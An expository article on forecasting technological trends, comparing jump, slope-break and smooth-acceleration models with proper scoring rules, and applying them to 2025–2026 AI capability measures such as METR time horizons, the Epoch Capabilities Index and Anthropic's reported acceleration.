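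They did not model jumps or slope breaks, but any in the data affected the errors they measured. In their simulations, occasional very large shocks raised errors mostly at short horizons. Average squared errors over ten or twenty years are therefore a poor way to tell a few large shocks from many small ones. In the real data, errors one and two years ahead were slightly larger than the model predicted. Occasional jumps could explain this, but the difference was within the margin of error.

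### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to S-curves, using data on the spread of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The best was an asymmetric curve that grows fastest at about 46% of its final level, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level.

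These technologies had all nearly finished spreading, so the study covers few that failed early. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also acknowledges that the curve's asymmetry constant came from the full histories, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. The thesis adds that pooling data can mislead, because the average of many logistic curves with different speeds and dates can look like a Gompertz curve even when no single technology follows one.

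In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting AI test scores. They divided 38 language models into four groups by release date and predicted each group's scores from the earlier groups. Forecasting the leading models' scores directly from release dates gave an average error of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extrapolating a general measure of ability and then converting it into a test score reduced the error to 0.082. All six methods used straight lines or S-curves, so the comparison did not test whether allowing for jumps would improve the forecasts.

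Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did include such a model. It compared eight curves, including a double exponential, a hyperbola and a pair of separate straight lines, one for AI models trained to reason at length and one for the rest. The pair can represent both a jump in level and a change in slope, and it forecast best on three of four measures of AI capability. But a forecaster could not have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first of them appeared in 2024, and the 1832 break in small arms has the same limitation.

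### Why average error misses jumps

All these studies rank curves mainly by average error, which is a poor guide to how well a curve predicts discontinuities. Suppose two models each make 100 one-year forecasts, and performance jumps tenfold in one of those years. Model A is more accurate in ordinary years, while model B partly anticipates the jump. The errors below are on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

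| | Ordinary years | Jump year | Mean error | Median error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| Model B | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.07 | 0.086 |

Model A has the lower mean and median error, even though it misses the jump completely. Model B has the lower root mean square error, but only because of a single year. The median error would be the same if the jump had been a thousandfold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that trend extrapolation cannot predict discontinuities, and this limit applies even to curves with a low average error.

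Space-weather forecasters face a similar problem, because they care most about occasional streams of fast solar wind. The model in *PROSWIN* (2026) forecast wind speed better on average than all the methods it was compared against, with an error of 43.4 km/s. For the peak speeds of the fast streams, its error was 46.6 km/s, slightly worse than the 43.9 km/s of a simple method that reuses earlier observations.

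One solution is to score events separately. *The Effect of Field Line Tracing Height on Wang-Sheeley-Arge Solar Wind Predictions* (2026) counts hits, misses and false alarms for the fast streams. A common summary of these counts is the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

In that study, changing one setting in the model produced more hits but tended to produce more false alarms, so a forecaster needs to count both. The same method would work for technological jumps, but most technologies have only one or two jumps, so the counts would have to come from many records.

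### Scoring a whole forecast

Nobody can predict the year of the next jump, but a forecaster can estimate its probability. A probabilistic forecast covers the whole range of outcomes. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

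(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table adds up the scores for a century with one jump.

| Stated chance of a jump each year | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 12.7 |

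Both rules rank the 1% forecast higher, but its Brier score is barely better than that of a forecast that rules out jumps. The logarithmic score is much better for rare events. It also gives an infinite penalty when an event happens that the forecaster gave no chance, and no number of good forecasts can make up for that.

For a quantity such as performance, the logarithmic score uses the forecast's probability density at the outcome. Another proper rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which is the error score in *PROSWIN*:

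CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ outcome)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and the second term is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of one exact number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it penalizes a missed jump less severely than the logarithmic score does.

Interval coverage is a separate check: about 90% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals. Wagenvoort found in hindcasts that the intervals for the spread of technologies were too narrow, and widened them. The intervals needed almost no widening for simulated data that followed the model, so the problem was a mismatch between the model and real technologies. The right width is still uncertain. The thesis and the working paper give similar median forecasts for solar energy in 2050, about 80 and 85 petawatt-hours a year, but their 90% intervals are 13–470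 and 18–290.

A model can have good coverage and still handle jumps badly. If jumps occur in 1% of years, they can all be among the 10% of outcomes expected to fall outside a 90% interval. The forecaster should therefore also check the extreme upper end. In 100 independent forecasts, one outcome on average should exceed the 99th percentile, but there is a 37% chance that none will, so a useful check needs many hundreds of forecasts.

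### What three models predict next

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the invented technology with the tenfold jump in year 80 stands at 3.00 in year 100, and its steady trend adds 0.02 a year. The table shows how far later points should lie above the steady trend under three models. In the slope-break row, for example, growth doubles to 0.04 a year in year 100.

| Model | Year 101 | Year 110 | After a surprisingly high point |
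|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration with independent noise | +0.04 | +0.39 | Later points return to the curve |
| Steady trend with rare jumps | 0, unless there is a jump | 0, unless there is a jump | Later points stay higher, but growth returns to 0.02 a year |
| Trend with slope breaks | +0.02 | +0.20 | The gap keeps growing by the same amount each year |

A jump model has a lopsided forecast, with most of the probability near the old trend and a small share far above it. If λ is the yearly chance of a jump, the forecast for next year is

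density = (1 − λ) × density without a jump + λ × density with a jump

If the chance of a jump in any one year is λ, the chance of at least one jump over h years is 1 − (1 − λ)^h. One jump in a century suggests a λ of about 1%, which gives about a 10% chance of a jump in the next ten years. But a single event is very little evidence about a rate. The 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.03% to 5.6% a year, which corresponds to a ten-year chance of about 0.3% to 43%.

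A base rate from other technologies can narrow this range. AI Impacts' figure of 1.4% for large, robust discontinuities is per data point, not per year, and comes from cases chosen because they looked abrupt, so it is a better guide to the upper end of the range than to the middle. The forecaster also needs a distribution of jump sizes, since twofold jumps are probably more common than tenfold ones.

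When a trend changes slope, by contrast, forecast errors grow over time. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the reversal. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 1970 would have underestimated costs by a growing margin for the next two decades. The plants' efficiency also broke from its trend, rising more than tenfold over about 80 years and then staying at 32–34% for half a century.

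### Ten more years of the invented technology

In year 110 the double exponential predicts 3.595 and the steady trend predicts 3.20. Suppose each forecast has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A point that lands exactly on one prediction favours it over the other by

exp[0.395² / (2 × 0.1²)] ≈ 2,400 to 1

This result is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that the forecaster knows both curves exactly. In practice the curves come from noisy data, and shocks may build up after the forecast. The table shows how much these uncertainties weaken the result.

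| Uncertainty in the forecasts | Odds for the double exponential if the point is at 3.595 | Odds for the steady trend if the point is at 3.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.1, curves known exactly | 2,400 to 1 | 2,400 to 1 |
| Error of 0.1, curves estimated from 20 points | 360 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| Accumulating shocks, K = 0.055 | 160 to 1 | 160 to 1 |
| Accumulating shocks, K = 0.15 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

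The second row assumes evenly spaced measurements, each with an error of 0.1, and a known jump date. Uncertainty about the constants then adds a standard deviation of about 0.12 to the double exponential's forecast, but only 0.05 to the steady trend's, because small errors in the estimated acceleration grow quickly beyond the data. The double exponential's wider forecast makes a result of 3.20 less surprising, so the curve is harder to refute.

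The last two rows use Farmer and Lafond's formula with correlated shocks, a growth rate estimated from the 20 years since the jump, and the same spread for both models. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and a technology growing at 4.7% a year would typically have a K of about 0.055. With a K of 0.15, as for solar modules, the point in year 110 has a 28% chance of lying closer to the wrong prediction. Even a point in year 130 would give odds of only about 6 to 1.

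The possibility of another jump further weakens the evidence for the double exponential. In the simplest case, with known curves and an error of 0.1, the odds in its favor were 2,400 to 1. If the steady trend has a 1% chance of a jump each year, and every size up to tenfold is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a modest jump could also produce a result of 3.595, and the odds fall to about 40 to 1. A higher chance of a jump would lower them more.

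Later points would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the point in year 110 is 0.39 above the steady trend. By year 120 the gap should be 0.88 under the double exponential, still 0.39 if there was a jump, and about 0.79 if growth rose to a new constant rate in year 100 (a slope break). A jump would be fairly easy to recognise, but the double exponential and the slope break would differ by only 0.09.

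### A protocol for forecasters

1. Preregister the analysis, including the forecast horizons, the scoring rules and the definition of a jump, for example a point at least ten years ahead of trend and at least twice the predicted level.

2. Include all three models from the table above, with a random walk with drift as a simple benchmark. Each should give a full probability distribution. The jump and slope-break models need their own base rates, preferably from other technologies.

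3. For each hindcast, use only what was available on the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) applies this rule by limiting AI forecasters to documents published before that date. For technology records, it also means leaving out later revisions and break dates that nobody yet knew about.

4. Refit every model at every date and forecast one, five and ten years ahead. Report the logarithmic score and the CRPS at each horizon. Score ordinary years and jumps separately, and count hits, misses and false alarms.

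5. Check the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, as well as the number of outcomes above the 99th percentile. If the intervals are too narrow, use hindcasts on other technologies to decide how much to widen them.

6. Run the same procedure on simulated records from each model. If it often picks the wrong model there, keep several models for the real forecast, whatever their scores.

7. Give each model a starting probability. When a new point arrives, multiply each probability by the density that the model gave to that point, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Two models that start level and differ by 2 to 1 on the new point end at 67% and 33%.

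8. Publish the forecasts with their dates, and state which results would count for or against each model. The author of Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and soon judged those for software engineering much too conservative. Without a dated forecast, it would have been easy to miss the size of that error.

9. After a surprising point, keep the jump, slope-break and acceleration explanations open until later points separate them. If the surprise suggests a new curve, score that curve only on data that arrive afterwards.

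## Jump, slope break or smooth acceleration in AI capability scores

AI developers release new models every few months, so a curve fitted to AI capability can be tested against new data within a year of publication. Forecasters have fitted an exponential, several superexponential curves and a logistic curve to much the same scores. In November 2026, a new argument began over whether Anthropic's progress had jumped, changed slope or been speeding up gradually.

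### What the scores measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1 of the time horizon, the human length of task that a model completes half the time, as the original method applied to a larger set of tasks. The set has 228 software tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For most of them METR timed software engineers and averaged the successful attempts. For the other 29% it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

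ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes. p is one half when α = β log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not build in the exponential growth on METR's chart.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests. It uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The index has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 150, a rise of roughly 18 points a year. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*,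 AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

When the index rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. A straight line in either the index or the logarithm of the horizon therefore means that the horizon's doubling time is constant, and doubling the line's slope halves the doubling time.

### The exponential and the superexponential against later scores

METR's original exponential doubled every seven months, but the pace has since quickened, so forecasts that kept the seven-month doubling time would have been increasingly too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

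Individual scores are much weaker evidence of this change. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Planned Obsolescence reports that Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours. A seven-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours, but that was still within METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

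Under one simple superexponential rule, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, which produces a hyperbola. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

The best-known superexponential forecast for AI appeared in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. According to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the scenario's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. GPT-5 had just scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon was about 55 minutes, less than a quarter of the forecast. This counts against that line,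 but a superexponential curve with weaker acceleration could have fitted the same scores.

The group's later forecasting model, which includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, was wrong in the opposite direction. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

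Their revised forecasts estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the constants. The full accelerating model, limited to simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. Over this short period, the choice of curve changes the forecast by only five to seven months, because both curves start from the new, faster pace.

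### The logistic curve that put the inflection in June 2025

The logistic curve fitted by Ge and colleagues made a much more restrictive prediction. METR had scored o3, from April 2025, at 92 minutes and Grok 4, from July, at 110 minutes. The curve's inflection point in June was therefore probably near 100 minutes, and its ceiling near 200 minutes.

Opus 4.5 had passed that ceiling by mid-January 2026. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February, but their data ended with a model from November 2025. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is also above the ceiling. The newer scores come from the larger set of tasks, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, the results generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

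The same curve had fitted the earlier data very well, with a mean squared error of 27 (measured in minutes), compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warned that these errors were calculated on the same data used for fitting, and that the two curves were fitted by different methods. They offered the curve to show that a plateau was plausible, not as a precise forecast.

They also fitted a model with two logistic curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train explicitly in 2024:

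horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The inflection dates were November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so Opus 4.6 is not evidence against it. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection, so under this model progress will slow unless there is another breakthrough.

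No slowdown had appeared by late 2026. The November update to METR's chart still shows some capabilities growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that this progress is becoming harder to measure. Adding a third logistic curve could reconcile the two-part model with the scores, but the model would then explain them only after the fact.

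### Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration since 2024

The shorter doubling times could come from smooth acceleration or from a break when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI compared these possibilities in April 2026, using hindcasts up to six months ahead as its main test.

| Measure | What it covers | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many different tests | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
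| Logarithm of METR's 50% horizon | Software tasks | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. None of the other seven curves could represent the jump because they all had to be continuous, including the line with an automatically chosen bend.

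The comparison is stronger evidence for acceleration than for a jump. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of one another. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

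More frequent releases can also look like faster progress if each release counts equally. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with daily values, and its main conclusions held. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, perhaps because developers have not concentrated on that kind of task. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be easy to miss.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, whose answers a computer can check. METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A curve fitted to checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other work.

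### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Epoch AI's analysis used public scores. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff also examined unreleased models and internal data, spending more than eleven weeks at the company and holding about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

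The main public evidence is a change of slope in the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's results:

| Estimate | New slope as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

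The range across analyses extends lower than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one method. The wider range also reflects how much the answer depends on the method. METR suggested that the all-developer figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to standard tests than those of its rivals.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily settle the dispute.

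The redactions matter most for judging what caused the change, because METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but its reasons are not public. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the cause affects the forecast. Further improvements take more work as researchers use up the easier ones, so the new pace can continue only if AI's contribution keeps growing. The curve steepens again if that contribution grows faster than necessary and flattens if it grows too slowly. A straight line after October 2025 would then be a temporary balance between steepening and flattening.

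A round number can also create an apparent break. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. A reader who compared "not yet 2" in August with "about 2" in November could see a sudden change even though the underlying estimates had hardly moved.

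### A level jump at Claude Mythos

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and proposed a different history. Anthropic's largest models belonged to the Opus family until the company introduced a larger family, Mythos. In dprkay's version the scores jump with the first Mythos model and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster growth begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio is 1.69.

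Anthropic's own earlier figures support a jump of some kind. Its frontier had been rising by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview came in 5.8 points above that line. Under AI Impacts' measure this is a discontinuity of only five months, but with a four-month doubling time, five months of progress would be a 2.4-fold rise in the time horizon. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the old line. This is easier to explain if much of the gain came from Mythos Preview's larger size than if all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster.

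A jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose the old rate never changed and the 5.8-point jump came halfway through the year after October 2025. A fitted line that bends in October 2025 but has no step would then rise about 1.5 times as fast after the bend as before it. If growth was also 1.63 times as fast after the jump, the ratio would be about 1.7. METR's main estimate is 1.9, with an interval that begins at 1.5. A jump alone is at the edge of that interval, while a jump with a smaller slope break is well inside it.

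The unreleased models' scores are the best evidence that a jump alone does not explain the gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores are consistent with a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out, and including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay also thinks the slope has changed, so they disagree only about how much of the gain to attribute to the jump.

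METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. dprkay suggests that METR's conclusion may apply only to the slope. One unusually large training run could still raise the level of capability scores without changing how fast compute grows over the long term.

When dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the line for the remaining Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one rate can't last. The Opus line may be steep because Anthropic could train these smaller models on Mythos outputs, in which case the faster rise would be a temporary catch-up. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the whole pattern may be noise.

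### Two breaks in one frontier trend

A frontier trend follows whichever developer is ahead, so its shape can change when the leader changes. The blogger nostalgebraist used this point to question METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. In the individual companies' scores, this was a break at OpenAI, which then took the lead. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old pace until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

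On this reading, each company sped up once, and the frontier never began advancing four times as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI research assistants, which were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. The obvious cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break, a year later, shouldn't have the same cause.

This could also explain METR's lower figure for all developers. Suppose OpenAI set the frontier, improving at a rate of 1 until September 2024 and 2 after that, so its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 was 1.68. If Anthropic's old rate was 1.2 on the same scale, a 1.9-fold increase would take it to 2.28. The frontier's pace would then rise from 1.68 to 2.28, a factor of only 1.36, which is close to METR's 1.4. The rate of 1.2 is an assumption, since nostalgebraist reports only that Anthropic's earlier slope was a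 bit higher than OpenAI's. But the example shows that METR's two figures are compatible with one break at each company.

A smooth accelerating curve fitted to the merged record would be misleading. In this example, the frontier's rate rises from 1 to 2 and then to 2.28, but someone who saw the first doubling, and then the reports of a second one at Anthropic, might expect a rate of 4.

A total can accelerate for a similar reason. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does, just as in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

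nostalgebraist's account has weaknesses too. The public scores for each company are sparse and noisy, so the two breaks may be less alike than they appear. A similar size also doesn't prove a similar cause. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, although one Anthropic researcher it quoted preferred an explanation that the report describes only as a redacted non-AI factor.

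### How the scale can create or hide a jump

All these readings assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this for METR's chart by replacing the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve, f:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and all 26 models in the study share it. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task takes humans 15 times as long as a 2-minute task but is about as hard for the models. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

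A flat stretch in the relationship between task difficulty and human time can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose difficulty usually rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. If ability improves by 2 units a year, the horizon normally doubles every six months. The 3.9 doublings between 2 and 30 minutes need only 0.78 units of ability in total, so a developer's models would cross that range in less than five months instead of almost two years. A steep stretch can hide a jump. If difficulty rose by 3 units per doubling, a sudden gain of 3 units in ability would appear as one ordinary doubling.

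The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions of their model and tested each on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The flat stretch therefore overlaps with the period just before the 2024 break. It can't explain the whole break, because the ECI and the mathematics index also accelerated, and neither uses human task times.

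Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into a task length. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of literal task lengths.

Errors in the human task times affect the level of the chart more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how those times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope could be affected if METR's more skilled engineers did the harder tasks, which has not been tested. Those tasks would then appear shorter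 than they should, and the horizon would appear to grow too slowly.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematics problems. Using a different success curve gave similar rankings, and horizons of the same order of magnitude, but the results depended on the human baseline and the family of problems.

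Capability indexes can also show a false slope break when the tests behind them change. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 tests, compared with 25 for earlier models, and that all the values on its chart shifted slightly. Stretching the whole scale evenly would leave a slope ratio of 1.9 unchanged, but stretching only the upper part would change it. If newer, harder tests placed strong models 30% further apart than the older tests would have, steady progress would look like a slope break with a ratio of 1.3.

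The same uncertainty will affect METR's longer tasks. The earlier set stopped at about 30 hours of human work, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty should continue beyond that point. A sudden rise on the extended chart could be a jump in ability or another range where difficulty barely increases with task length.

### Data that could separate the readings

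Future scores from a fixed set of tests would help distinguish a jump, a slope break and smooth acceleration. The table starts all three patterns at the same level in October 2026. It uses a current rate of 29 AECI points a year for a slope break and 25 for a jump followed by the smaller slope change. For smooth acceleration, it assumes the rate starts at 29 and doubles every year.

| Reading | Anthropic's gain after 6 months | After 12 months | What to expect at OpenAI |
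|---|---|---|---|
| Slope break caused by AI research assistance | 14.5 points | 29 points | A second speedup as its own AI tools reach a similar level |
| Jump at Mythos plus a smaller slope break | 12.5 | 25 | A jump if it introduces a similarly larger model |
| Reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic | 14.5 | 29 | No second speedup from this cause |
| Smooth acceleration | 17 | 42 | A gradual rise in the rate |

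If the final score had an error of 2 points and the predictions were known exactly, smooth acceleration would be easy to distinguish from a slope break after a year. After six months, the odds between them would be less than 3 to 1. The slope break and the jump would differ by only 4 points after a year, which gives odds of about 8 to 1. Uncertainty about the current rates would weaken all these results.

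Anthropic's future scores can't distinguish AI research assistance from a late start in reinforcement learning, because both explanations predict the same line for the company. OpenAI's scores can distinguish them, and so could Anthropic's records of how much computing power it used for reinforcement learning before and after October 2025. Nostalgebraist's late-start explanation would gain support if that amount rose sharply just before the break, and lose support if it grew steadily throughout.

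To locate a jump at Mythos, analysts would need scores on the same tests from many versions of both model families, with each version dated by when its training finished. They could then compare models trained with similar amounts of compute. If the Mythos models scored above the old trend only because they were larger, most of the gap should disappear in that comparison. If Anthropic's methods had begun to improve faster, models of the same size should also pull further ahead of the old trend with each new version.
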